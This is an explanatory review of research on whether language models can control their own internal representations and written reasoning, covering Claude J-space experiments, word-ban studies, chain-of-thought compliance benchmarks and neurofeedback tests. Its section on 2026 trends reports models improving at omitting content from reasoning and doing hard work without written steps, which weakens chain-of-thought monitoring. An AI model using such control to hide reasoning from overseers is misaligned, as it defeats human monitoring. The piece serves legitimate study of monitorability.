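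In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations. The share is smaller, about 6 or 7 per cent, for concept vectors made with the "Tell me about aquariums" recipe. Most of what such a vector captures therefore lies outside the J-space, so the two methods could give different answers about the same thought.

That small component strongly affects what the model reports. When researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was high on the list just before it answered. After they replaced the "Soccer" vector with the one for "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. They also swapped the two parts of concept vectors separately, at equal strength. Swapping the J-space part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the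 much larger remainder.

### Thinking about fruit while copying a sentence

To test control, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. They read the activations at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly" where copying gives the model no reason to represent fruit. "Orange" topped the list at several layers, and "lemon" sometimes came close. At other layers the list included "thinking", "imagine" and "focused", which describe the task rather than the fruit. In the last few layers the list changed to "edly", the rest of "crookedly".

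In another trial, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At "ook", the list began with "arithmetic" and "math", then showed "nine" in later layers and "seven" later still. This is better evidence of silent work than "orange", which is an ordinary association with "citrus fruits". To get "nine", the model has to square three, and the numbers appeared in the order a person would calculate them.

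The researchers also gave the model two silent tasks at once. When it had to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both often appeared at the same token, about as often as chance would predict. A concept and a sum rarely overlapped. Where one was present, the other was present only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent in a shuffled control. For example, the model might represent fruit at "ook" and the answer to the sum at "on", a few tokens later. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the sentence in 95 per cent of trials when the sum was the only silent task, and in 72 per cent when the model also had to think about something else. Like the algebra experiment on Gemma, this experiment tests how added load affects thinking about something, but not how it affects suppressing it.

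### Naming a word does most of the work

Gurnee and colleagues then ran many trials on Claude models of different sizes. They counted a concept as present if it ranked first on the list at any layer and any token of the copied sentence. They tried five to eight wordings of each condition, except the one with no instruction. The table shows the pattern for thinking about a concept and for silent arithmetic.

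| Condition | Example | How often the concept appeared |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | The prompt doesn't bring it up | Almost never |
| Mention | The prompt names it and asks for nothing | In most trials |
| Focus | "Concentrate on X while you write" | Only modestly more often than after a mention |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below the mention level, but above zero |
| Don't think | "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as after a mention |

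The concept almost never appears when the model gets no instruction and appears in most trials under "focus", but a bare mention of the concept produces most of that rise. Compared with a bare mention, the instruction to concentrate makes the concept appear only slightly more often, and the instruction not to think about it reduces its appearance little or not at all. Comparing "focus" only with no instruction would therefore exaggerate the model's control.

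The exception was calling the concept irrelevant, which lowered the rate well below the mention level in every model. So a model can represent a concept named in the prompt less strongly than it would by default. But the example wording gives information about the task rather than an instruction to suppress the concept. The model may simply draw less on that part of the prompt, whereas a ban makes the concept relevant.

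This would fit Lindsey's idea that instructions tag a word as worth attending to or not, but it is still a guess. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found the mechanism that brings a concept into the J-space. Nanda and two of his students tried to replicate the control experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and had "moderate success", according to his commentary. He was surprised that telling a model to think about something worked at all, and says he has no good explanation of how it works.

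The results were less clear in a third task, in which the model had to keep a silent count of the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, "forty" appeared on the list, but so did 39, 41 and "fifty". In Claude Opus 4.5, between 14 and 56 per cent of the top-ranked numbers were correct, depending on how the prompt asked for the count.

### Failing to suppress a thought is different from making it worse

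The paper and Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), both compare these results to the white bear. The summary reports that a concept was much more active when Claude was told not to think about it than when the prompt never mentioned it, and concludes that telling Claude to avoid a thought partly brings it to mind.

That is true of the instruction as a whole, but the ban itself may contribute nothing. Suppose a concept appears in 0 per cent of trials when the prompt doesn't name it, and in 70 per cent both when the prompt merely names it and when the prompt bans it. The ban would seem to backfire if compared only with the first condition, but it has no effect beyond that of naming the concept. A true ironic effect would require a rate clearly above 70 per cent under the ban, perhaps 90.

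The reported results resemble the case where banning a concept and merely mentioning it have the same effect. They therefore show that the ban failed to suppress the concept, but not that it backfired. Wegner's white bear experiment didn't include this comparison, so it can't show how often the students would have thought of the bear after a passing mention.

The ban may have had an effect that this way of counting would not detect. A concept that ranks first at a single token counts the same as one that ranks first throughout the sentence. A ban could therefore make the concept's appearances shorter or longer than a mention does, without changing the percentage of trials in which it appears.

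This may also help explain why the "don't think" instruction seemed much more effective in the Gemma 3 27B replication, where the trace was close to the level for a prompt that never named the word. That study averaged the trace over the whole sentence, so one brief spike would hardly have changed the average. The models and wordings also differed, and concept vectors mostly measure what lies outside the J-space. Applying both methods to the same runs would show which of these differences matters.

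### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

An instruction might change only the words a model is ready to use, or it might change how the model represents the material itself. To distinguish these possibilities, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. They also asked it to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, that a noun was a verb, and that a lowercase word was in capitals. They used 24 examples for each of the four properties.

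The researchers took two measurements while the model read each example. The first was the strength of the property's name, such as "python", in the J-lens. The second was the output of a probe for the property itself. They made the probe by comparing activations for real Python with activations for other code, then removed its J-space component.

Telling the model to imagine a property typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations. The probe stayed within about one standard deviation of its usual level, whereas genuine examples, such as Python code, moved it by three to six. The model had "python" available as a word but still processed the code as JavaScript.

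The reverse also happened when a sentence that really was in the past tense moved the probe by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the list. Whether such a word appears can depend on what the model is asked to do. In one test, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to continue the passage, the model correctly chose "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared on the list. When the model was asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three places in the passage.

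These results suggest that instructions affect the J-space more than the rest of the model's processing. They may still affect that other processing in ways the probes missed, since each probe tests for only one property. The model kept treating JavaScript as JavaScript, but this isn't a failure of control, since a person who imagines that a red apple is green also still sees a red one. The experiment tested only imagining, so it doesn't show whether a banned concept leaves a trace outside the J-space.

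### "Damn"

The J-lens doesn't require researchers to choose a word in advance, so it can turn up words they weren't looking for. When the team told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying the sentence about the painting, "bridge" appeared on the list anyway, along with "damn". In the base model, "Golden" appeared, as did general words such as "thinking" and "thoughts", but "damn" did not appear at the tokens the team examined.

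They repeated the test with 40 concepts, made up of 30 famous names and ten common nouns. Both models copied the sentence perfectly every time. Both also failed to keep the concept out, since it reached the top five at some token in nearly every trial, whether the prompt asked them to think about it or not to. What differed was how often words about failure reached the top five:

| Model and instruction | Words beginning with "fail" | "Damn" |
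|---|---|---|
| After post-training, "don't think" | 93% | 82% |
| Base model, "don't think" | 17% | 30% |
| Either model, "think" | 0% | 0% |

Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a trace of metacognition, in which the model assesses its own thinking. They group it with other possible signs of self-monitoring, such as the word "BUT" appearing when someone has prefilled an answer that goes against the model's preferences. But they call the interpretation of "damn" more speculative than the others, because they haven't shown that the failure causes these words. The instruction alone might cause them. Anthropic leaves this caveat out of its summary, though it hedges by writing that Claude "seems to notice" when its control fails.

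The caveat is important because the model failed to suppress the concept in nearly every trial, leaving hardly any successes to compare with the failures. "Damn" would therefore appear just as often if it were a response to the instruction alone. Stories and jokes about trying not to think of something usually end with someone thinking of it, and a model trained on them could easily link the instruction with failure. The base model's 17 and 30 per cent suggest that some of this association exists before post-training. Post-training might then have turned it into real monitoring or only strengthened it.

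A better test would start with instructions that sometimes suppress the concept. If the model monitors its own thinking, "damn" should be more common in trials where the concept appears despite the instruction, and it should come after the concept. Researchers could also remove the concept's J-lens vector while leaving the instruction in place. If "damn" disappeared, the failure to suppress the concept would be a plausible cause, but if it stayed, the instruction would be a more likely one.

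### Keeping a concept in mind to avoid saying it

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop global workspace theory, which is behind the paper's title. According to the theory, most of the brain's work happens in separate specialised systems, and a thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that makes it available to all of them. Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment on a draft, and some of their suggestions led to new experiments. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they look for global availability, which means that the system can use a piece of information flexibly for many purposes, and for self-monitoring. They think the J-space meets the first criterion and shows preliminary signs of the second.

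One of the tests they suggested concerns control directly. In Gurnee and colleagues' version, the model read a sentence that implied something without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the implied country or any country the sentence was *not* describing. The second task requires holding back the answer that comes most easily. The researchers used 63 items on which the model could do both tasks, then removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept (here, "France") at different layers.

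Removing the vector for France in the later layers of the J-space made the model less likely to say "France" in reply to either question. Removing it in the earlier layers hardly affected how well the model could name France, but made the model roughly five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name somewhere else. Removing the vector for another concept of the same kind had significantly less effect.

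Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the model uses the early J-space to suppress a response it would otherwise give, and they compare this to the role of the prefrontal cortex in people and other primates. This is some of the best evidence that models have a form of control, because when the researchers changed the representation, the model's ability to hold back an answer also changed. But the model only had to keep the word "France" out of its output, and it was not required to avoid thinking of it.

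The result also complicates the high standard for thought suppression, which requires the trace of a banned word to be as weak as if nobody had mentioned it. The model needed some representation of France to avoid saying it. Similarly, the monitor in ironic process theory needs some representation of the unwanted thought to detect it. If a model treats "don't think about bread" much like "don't mention bread", some of the trace of "bread" that remains in the J-space may be helping it comply.

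Dehaene and Naccache are more cautious about self-monitoring. They suggested looking for signs that the J-space encodes errors and confidence, and they describe the "damn" result as "something similar." They say the word appears after the model fails to comply. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the experiment can't separate the effect of the failure from the effect of the instruction.

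They also list differences between Claude and people that limit the comparison. Human working memory holds perhaps three or four items. Their first draft questioned whether a J-space with room for about 25 words could create a similar bottleneck, but later analyses found that it holds only about six unrelated ideas at a time, with one or two in any single layer. Claude also has no body, and conversations leave no lasting memory in its connections.

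The most important difference for thought control is that a model has little spontaneous activity. Loops in the brain keep thoughts going when nothing prompts them, but a language model computes only when it has text to process. Dehaene and Naccache see a partial analogy to mind-wandering when a model is told to talk to itself at length, since each word it produces becomes input for the next. Even then, a prompt has started the process, and the model can continue only by writing more text.

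## What a ban on a word does to a model's text, reasoning and activations

A banned word can appear in a model's answer, in the reasoning that many models write before answering, or in the activations that produce both. In the copying experiments, the answer almost never contained the banned word, because copying a sentence left the model little opportunity to write other words. A model told not to mention sheep has many more chances to do so when it writes freely about farm animals.

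### Does a ban make the word more likely?

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested whether banning a word backfires in a model under cognitive load, as ironic process theory predicts thought suppression does in people. The team wrote 5,000 prompts, called ReboundBench. Each prompt introduces a topic, bans a word with "do not mention", and continues with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, which stands in for cognitive load. The team then measured how likely the model was to produce the banned word next.

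Some distractors stayed on the topic, such as a sentence about cows and pigs after a ban on "sheep". Others were grammatical filler with little content, or repeated nearby text without the banned word. In eight of the nine open models, the word became much more likely soon after the ban, an effect the paper calls "rebound". The ninth, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little rebound or even the opposite. On-topic distractors generally produced the most rebound and repetition the least.

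Unlike the rebound in the white bear experiments, this one comes while the ban is still in force. The team calculates it as:

rebound = log₂ *p*(word after this distractor) − average log₂ *p*(word after the longest distractors)

If the probability of "sheep" is 1 in 1,000 after the longest distractors and 8 in 1,000 just after the ban, the rebound is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. But the longest distractors put about a thousand tokens between the ban and the measurement, so a positive score shows only that "sheep" is more likely when the prompt has named it recently. A prompt that said "Sheep are farm animals" might have the same effect, because language models tend to reuse words from recent text. "Sheep" is also a natural word after a sentence about cows and pigs, even without a ban.

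Mann and colleagues also describe matched prompts without the ban, but these seem to leave out the banned word too. To show that the ban backfires, they would need a baseline of prompts that mention the word without banning it.

The paper's abstract states that rebound intensifies with longer distractors, but its table of results fits this poorly. In the eight models with a clear effect, rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of distractor lengths, for every type of distractor. That looks like a recently mentioned word fading, whereas ironic process theory predicts that cognitive load will bring the thought back.

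The team switched off the attention heads of Llama 3 8B one at a time to find the source of the effect. Typically, 15 to 20 of the more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80 per cent of the rebound. Heads in the first eight layers tended to make the banned word less likely. The heads that suppressed it most strongly were in layers 8 to 13, and those that did most to make it more likely were in layers 12 to 17.

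The paper describes this pattern as "a kind of internal struggle". Alternatively, some heads may simply copy words from earlier text while others discourage repetition, with or without a ban. Earlier research found a head of the second kind in GPT-2 Small. Switching off the same heads after a neutral mention of sheep would help distinguish the two explanations.

### The attentional white bear

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the banned concept in the activations. They spell out what a strict ironic effect would require. If *f* is a probe's score for the concept, then:

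*f*(banned) > *f*(mentioned)

They mostly found a different order:

*f*(mentioned) > *f*(banned) ≫ *f*(absent)

The experiment used 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, and 136 writing tasks such as "Describe an arctic environment." To each task the researchers added one of the following:

- nothing;
- an instruction to include a white bear;
- a ban on mentioning a white bear;
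- a ban on mentioning "a large white mammal living in arctic regions";
- a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers.

They trained probes at each layer to tell texts that evoke the concept from similar texts that do not. The probes give a score between 0 and 1. These are some of the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, the main model:

| Tokens at which they read the activations | Layer | No mention | Ban | "Include" |
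|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's own tokens | 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| The concept's own tokens | 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| The concept's own tokens | 16 | 0.260 | 0.829 | 0.895 |
| The concept's own tokens | 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |
| Average over all tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.792 | 0.761 |
| Last token only | 3 | 0.389 | 0.667 | 0.366 |

When the prompt bans the concept, the probe's score is far higher than when the prompt doesn't mention it, and nearly as high as when the prompt tells the model to include it. Much of this is because the probe is largely detecting that the prompt contains the words "white bear". The score is already 0.802 under both instructions at layer 0, before the model's layers have processed the prompt.

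In the bottom row, the score under the ban is almost double the score under "include". This looks like a true ironic effect, but the concept's position in the prompt may fully explain it. In the paper's example, the ban ends with the concept ("Do not mention white bear."), while the other instruction continues for three more words ("Include white bear in the description."), so the last token is closer to the concept in the ban. The difference also reverses in deeper layers, where the score falls under the ban and stays high under "include".

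The paper's "mentioned" condition asks the model to write about the concept, so it isn't a neutral mention either. It corresponds to "think about aquariums" in Lindsey's experiment. The study therefore shows that a concept is slightly weaker when it is banned than when it is requested, but it doesn't settle whether a ban adds anything to a bare mention.

The ban that describes the concept without naming it gives better evidence that the effect depends on more than the word itself. It produced an average score of 0.55 in Llama, compared with 0.14 for no mention and 0.77 for "include", and the order was the same in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. So these models apparently identified the concept from its description. But a description without a ban might well have had the same effect, and the researchers didn't test one.

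They also measured attention to the tokens that name the concept. On average, it was slightly lower under a ban (a share of 0.010, against 0.012 for "include"), as Lindsey's tagging explanation predicts. But a few heads in the middle layers attended more to those tokens under a ban, the strongest by 0.068. These heads might help the model keep track of what it must avoid, though the study doesn't show what happens without them.

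### Did the concept leak into the text?

Ramnauth and Scassellati report that the model named the concept in 48.3 per cent of its answers when the prompt asked for it, in 10 per cent when the prompt gave no instruction, and never under a ban. The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because their method removes answers that break the ban before the analysis. The ban condition has 375 answers, while the others have 408. If all 33 missing answers named the concept, the real rate was about 8 per cent, close to the 10 per cent with no instruction.

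They then tested whether the remaining answers drifted towards the banned concept in meaning. Average similarity to the concept was 0.285 for answers under the ban, 0.273 for matching answers with no instruction, and about 0.395 for answers that had been asked to include the concept. The drift under the ban is statistically reliable but tiny. Similarity was higher still, at 0.297, when the ban concerned something unrelated, such as flowers when the concept being measured was white bears. Removing the answers that broke the ban from only one side makes both comparisons harder to interpret, so the case for leakage is weak.

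### Following instructions about written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before the final answer. Companies and government testers read it to check what a model is doing, so they want to know how much an instruction can shape it. The chain of thought is text the model produces, like the answer, so keeping a word out of it is closer to not saying the word than to not thinking it.

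*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 300 questions, each with an instruction such as staying under a word limit, using only capital letters or avoiding commas. The same instructions applied once to the reasoning and once to the answer. On average, the models followed the instruction in 57.3 per cent of answers and 15.6 per cent of reasoning texts. The best model, Qwen3 235B, reached 78.7 and 25 per cent.

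Whether models complied depended heavily on the instruction. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the language the prompt asked for, but no model reasoned entirely in capitals when asked to. When told to work out 10 + 5 in fewer than five words of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 began by restating the instruction and exceeded the limit before it reached the sum.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, describes a larger benchmark called CoT-Control. Some of its more than 13,000 tasks forbid words that are relevant to the problem, which is harder than avoiding an unrelated topic, such as aquariums in a sentence about a clock. The 13 models tested complied in 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of their reasoning texts.

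The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, and then kept breaking it. This is better evidence that a model can detect its own failure than the word "damn" in Claude's activations, because the models were referring to a failure already in the text. It also means that a model can detect a failure without correcting it.

Length probably explains part of the gap between reasoning and answers, since a single slip breaks a ban. Suppose a model has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the word out of each sentence, independently of the others. It then has a 90 per cent chance (0.99^10) of keeping the word out of a ten-sentence answer, but a 13 per cent chance (0.99^200) of keeping it out of 200 sentences of reasoning. OpenAI did find that compliance fell when models reasoned for longer. Length is a less convincing explanation for the total failure on capital letters,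 which occurred on short and easy questions too.

Training may also affect compliance. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on examples of reasoning that followed instructions, and its compliance rose from 11 to 27 per cent. OpenAI avoids directly rewarding or penalising the content of its leading models' reasoning, so those models may have had little chance to learn to follow instructions about how they reason. OpenAI says it doesn't know why compliance is so low.

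### The rise during 2026

Compliance later rose from 16.1 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, according to the trade news site Forkast, which cites OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The figures probably come from CoT-Control, since OpenAI had promised in March to report such scores with future models. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI confirms that the newer model controls its written reasoning better.

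It's unclear what caused the jump. In March OpenAI had reported that training a small Olmo model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, cut its score more than tenfold. A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase this kind of control. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards.

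The UK's AI Security Institute concludes in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it expected. The institute also tested whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Because the models had explicit instructions, the result measures how well they obey and doesn't show how often they would leave something out unprompted.

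### What success in one place implies about the others

An answer that leaves out a banned word is weak evidence that the model also kept it out of its activations or written reasoning. Claude copied its sentence perfectly while failing to suppress the banned concept in its activations, and models follow instructions much better in their answers than in their written reasoning.

A model's activations may still represent a banned word that its written reasoning leaves out, because a model can do some of the work without writing it down. For example, a model that never mentions the number seven in its reasoning may still have calculated with it. 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take the student about six minutes.

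Inferring that a word is absent from the text because it is absent from the activations is safer than the reverse. A model is unlikely to write "sheep" unless its final activation favours "sheep". If researchers could show that the word was absent from the final activation at every token, they could expect it to be absent from the text too. They rarely can, because an average over a sentence may hide a spike at one token.

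A model that suppressed a banned concept in its activations could even obey the ban less well in its text. Removing the early J-space vector for "France" had this effect when Claude had to name another country. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the trace they found may likewise help a model to check its text against the ban. Researchers could test this by weakening the banned concept in the activations while a model writes freely, then counting how often the word appears. If it appeared more often, the trace had been helping the model to obey. If it appeared less often, the trace had been making the word more likely to appear.

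## Neurofeedback experiments: can a model move a score computed from its own activations?

In the experiments so far, the prompt named or described what the model had to think about or avoid. A stricter test would hide the target and show the model only a score that depends on its activations. If the model could move the score on request, it might be controlling an internal state that nobody had described to it.

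The idea comes from human neurofeedback, in which a person sees a signal from their own brain and learns to shift it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) describes a typical version. Someone looks at a face while a scanner records their brain activity. A program that can already recognise the activity that goes with liking a face turns the recording into a score, which sets the size of a circle on a screen. The person knows only that the goal is to enlarge the circle, and learns how by trial and error.

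People might also change over a long session for other reasons, such as boredom or practice, so experimenters often give a comparison group sham feedback, such as a recording of someone else's signal. In the EEG study *Closed-loop neurofeedback reshapes preparatory brain states to bias subsequent pain processing*, by Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, people learned to strengthen a brain rhythm called alpha before a painful stimulus when the feedback was real, but not when it was sham.

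### Labels from a model's own activations

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), Li, Xiong and colleagues adapted neurofeedback to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used short first-person sentences describing acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations across its tokens and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction. They labelled sentences that scored above the median 1 and the others 0.

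The prompt showed the model up to 256 of these labelled sentences. It described the label as a score of "the activation of your brain" while speaking the sentence, but didn't say which direction the score measured. The model then had one of three tasks:

- **Reporting:** predict the label of a new sentence.
- **Explicit control:** write a new sentence that imitates label 1 or label 0.
- **Implicit control:** follow the same instruction, except that the researchers prefill the answer with a random sentence from the dataset. The model can't choose the words, so it has to shift its activations in some other way.

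One of the directions had a clear meaning, because it came from a probe that distinguished morally acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. The others were principal components, directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Most of these overlapped little or not at all with the moral direction.

The team measured control as *d*, as in the white bear meta-analysis, here comparing the model's scores when it imitated label 1 with those when it imitated label 0. They swapped the labels in half of the trials so that a model could not succeed just by reacting to the digits.

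The moral direction was the easiest to control, and high-ranked components were easier to control than low-ranked ones. Control grew stronger with more examples, and control of the moral direction was generally stronger in larger models and deeper layers. Implicit control followed a similar pattern but was much weaker, and it had almost no effect in the early layers. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push its activations further along the moral direction than they went without the instruction.

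Li and colleagues also measured how selective the control was by dividing the effect on the target direction by the average effect on all the components they measured. This ratio was above 1 for components ranked 1 to 32 and below 1 for those ranked 128 and 512. They infer that the model can control a space of between 32 and 128 dimensions, out of the thousands in its activations. The estimate is rough because it rests on seven components, and because a ratio of 1 means only that the target moved as much as the measured components did on average. The control was also not very precise, since prompts aimed at a high-ranked component usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other directions did.

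### Raising the score by choosing the topic

A model could pass the explicit task without any access to its activations. Suppose that activations have only two numbers and the chosen direction is (0.6, 0.8). The score is then 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. The prompt shows the sentences and labels below, but not the numbers in between:

| Sentence | Average activation | Score | Label |
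|---|---|---|---|
| I helped a neighbour carry her shopping. | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 1 |
| I gave blood this morning. | (2, 1.5) | 2.4 | 1 |
| I kept a wallet that I found. | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | 0 |
| I lied to get a refund. | (−2, 1) | −0.4 | 0 |

Anyone reading the sentences and labels would guess that 1 means good behaviour. Told to imitate label 1, the model writes "I drove my grandmother to the hospital", which produces the activation (3, 0.5) and a score of 2.2. Told to imitate label 0, it writes "I blamed a colleague for my mistake", which produces (−1, 0.5) and a score of −0.2. The model creates this gap of 2.4 only by choosing what to write about. Each sentence would have had the same score if someone else had typed it, so the gap doesn't show that the model can control its activations in any other way.

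Now suppose the model must say "The bus came at noon" under both instructions, so it can no longer choose a topic. The sentence normally produces the activation (1, 0.5), which gives a score of 1. If the activation became (1.5, 0.5) when the model was aiming for label 1, the score would rise to 1.3, and the increase of 0.3 would have to come from a change in how the model processed the sentence.

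The implicit task fixes the words in this way, but Aoki and colleagues argue that the objection still applies. After reading the examples, the model may prepare to write something kind, and its activations may reflect that plan even while it processes the prefilled sentence. This resembles the earlier worry that a concept vector partly measures a readiness to speak. The labelled examples may also work much like a direct instruction to think about kindness, which models can follow.

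Aoki and colleagues say the test lacks privileged access. People have privileged access to their own hunger, for example, because they can feel it, while others have to infer it from signs such as a facial expression. By the team's definition, a language model has privileged access to information only if it can use the information because it is in the model's internal states, and someone who sees only the model's input and output can't reliably work it out.

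They illustrate the danger with research on temperature, a setting that determines how randomly a model picks its words. One model could apparently report its own temperature. But when researchers asked it for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. Another model could also guess the temperature just as well from the same text.

The reporting task has the same weakness, since a model may predict the label from the topic of the sentence. Researchers can address this by changing the activations directly. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) had models predict how strongly they were representing one of two competing answers, such as Paris and New York. The predictions were often well above chance, and they changed when the researchers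 artificially strengthened one answer. This is better evidence that a report depends on activations, although strengthening "New York" might also have influenced the prediction directly. The experiment also tested only whether models can report an internal state, not whether they can change it.

### A fixed sentence and an unexplained score

Aoki and colleagues designed a control task in which they prompt the model to get the highest possible score but output only one given sentence. After each reply, for 50 turns, the model receives a score from 0 to 100. The score comes from a probe for positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth, but the prompt doesn't mention this. Since the sentence never changes, someone reading the conversation could not tell what the score measures.

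Each sentence went through three versions of the task. In the first, the score rose with the probe's estimate that the sentence was, say, positive. In the second, the score rose as that estimate fell. In the third, the scores were random. A model that can control its activations should move them in opposite directions in the first two versions.

The team tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen3 8B and 32B, using about 250 sentences from each of three datasets and probes at five depths. They also asked the models, outside the feedback conversation, whether the sentence was positive or negative, acceptable or unacceptable, or true or false. That gave 120 comparisons, half on the probe and half on the models' own judgements:

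| Property | Significant results in the expected direction | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 24 | 40 |
| Moral acceptability | 13 | 40 |
| Truth | 8 | 40 |
| All | 45 | 120 |

All the effects were small, at less than half a standard deviation for the probe. Of the 45 significant results, 19 came from Qwen3 8B and only six from the larger Qwen3 32B. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not show reliable control.

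The feedback did affect the activations, but often not in the way the model was supposed to change them. The team corrected for the number of tests, so only about two of the 45 results should be false positives. But in at least ten of the 60 comparisons on the probe, the difference was clearly in the wrong direction (a one-sided *p* above 0.99).

Some of the apparent successes may come from the model reacting to its scores rather than controlling its activations. At the middle layer, the sentiment probe's estimate rose during the conversation in all three versions, including the one with random scores. This rise would have made the scores improve when positive sentiment earned points and worsen when negative sentiment did. Reading the good news of improving scores could make the activations more positive than reading the bad news of worsening ones, which would produce a gap in the expected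 direction without any control. This explanation would also fit the order of the results, since sentiment is more closely related to good and bad news than truth is.

Hiding the rule doesn't seem to be what made the task hard. When the prompt explained that the score came from a probe on the model's activations, 38 of the 120 results were significant, and the largest effect on the probe was a quarter of a standard deviation.

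### Letting another model write the sentences

The fixed-sentence results leave open why models did so much better when they wrote their own text. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, set out three hypotheses for why a score might move as instructed:

- The conversation reveals which sentences score well, and the model chooses its sentences accordingly. This requires no access to its activations.
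- The model uses access to its own activations to choose its sentences.
- The model changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it.

To test whether access to its own activations helps a model choose sentences, the team split the task between two models. A "writer" produced a sentence and a "subject" processed it. The writer saw a score computed from the subject's activations and tried to raise or lower it over 20 turns. An outside writer can learn which sentences work, but it has no access to the subject's activations. If that access helps, a model should move its own score further than an equally skilled outsider can.

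Five models played both roles in every combination, with 42 different scores. The researchers designed most of the scores to be hard to guess from the text. One measured how sharply the activations changed direction from one token to the next. They scaled all the scores so that typical sentences score about 50 and nearly all sentences fall within a 100-point range.

In one session, Qwen3.5 27B tried to raise its own score by trial and error. The opening sentence, about subcontractors, scored 61. The model then wrote a sentence about an ancient library, which scored 78, and one about a glowing artefact, which scored 21.

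Some writers are better than others, and some subjects' scores are easier to move. The team estimated both from the pairs in which writer and subject were different models, then predicted how far each model should move its own score:

predicted shift = average shift + writer's skill + subject's susceptibility

Suppose the average pair produces a shift of 5 points, and a model produces shifts 12 points larger than average when it writes and 1 point larger than average when it is the subject. It should then move its own score by 5 + 12 + 1 = 18 points. Only a larger shift would suggest that it had used its own activations to choose sentences.

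By the last turn, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the requested direction and Qwen3.5 27B by 11. Both moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better on itself than the formula predicted. There was no sign that access to their own activations helped the models choose sentences, though a small advantage could have gone undetected.

Gemma's scores did not move when an outside writer, Mistral Small 3.2 or OLMo 3.1, wrote the sentences. If Gemma had moved its scores mainly by changing how it processed the sentences, they should have moved whichever model wrote them. So much of Gemma's 24-point shift probably came from learning which sentences to write, even though the scores were meant to be hard to guess.

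### What remains when the sentence is fixed

Baldelli and colleagues then fixed the sentence, as Aoki and colleagues had done, but prefilled it at every turn so that the models wrote nothing at all. They tested ten models on 40 sentences for 30 turns each. In separate sessions, the instructions asked for the highest or the lowest possible score. Activations also drift as a conversation gets longer, so the team subtracted the results of sessions with random scores:

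gap = (real − random, when told to raise) − (real − random, when told to lower)

If real feedback raises the score by 2 points more than random feedback under "raise", and lowers it by 1 point more under "lower", the gap is 2 − (−1) = 3. If real feedback adds 2 points under both instructions, the gap is 0. These are the results next to those for free writing:

| Model | Shift in its own score when writing freely | Gap with the sentence fixed |
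|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 24 points | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 11 points | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | not tested | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Mistral Small 3.2, OLMo 3.1 | within 1 point of zero | within 0.2 of zero |
| Four other models | not tested | within 0.2 of zero |

The gap counts movement in both directions, so the contrast between the columns is larger than it looks. With the sentence fixed, Qwen3.5 27B could move its score by only about a point each way on average. But the gaps in the two Qwen models appeared within a few turns and persisted, and they were about the same whether or not the prompt explained the score. Gemma's gap appeared only in the last turns, and by the end it was visible only when the prompt explained the score.

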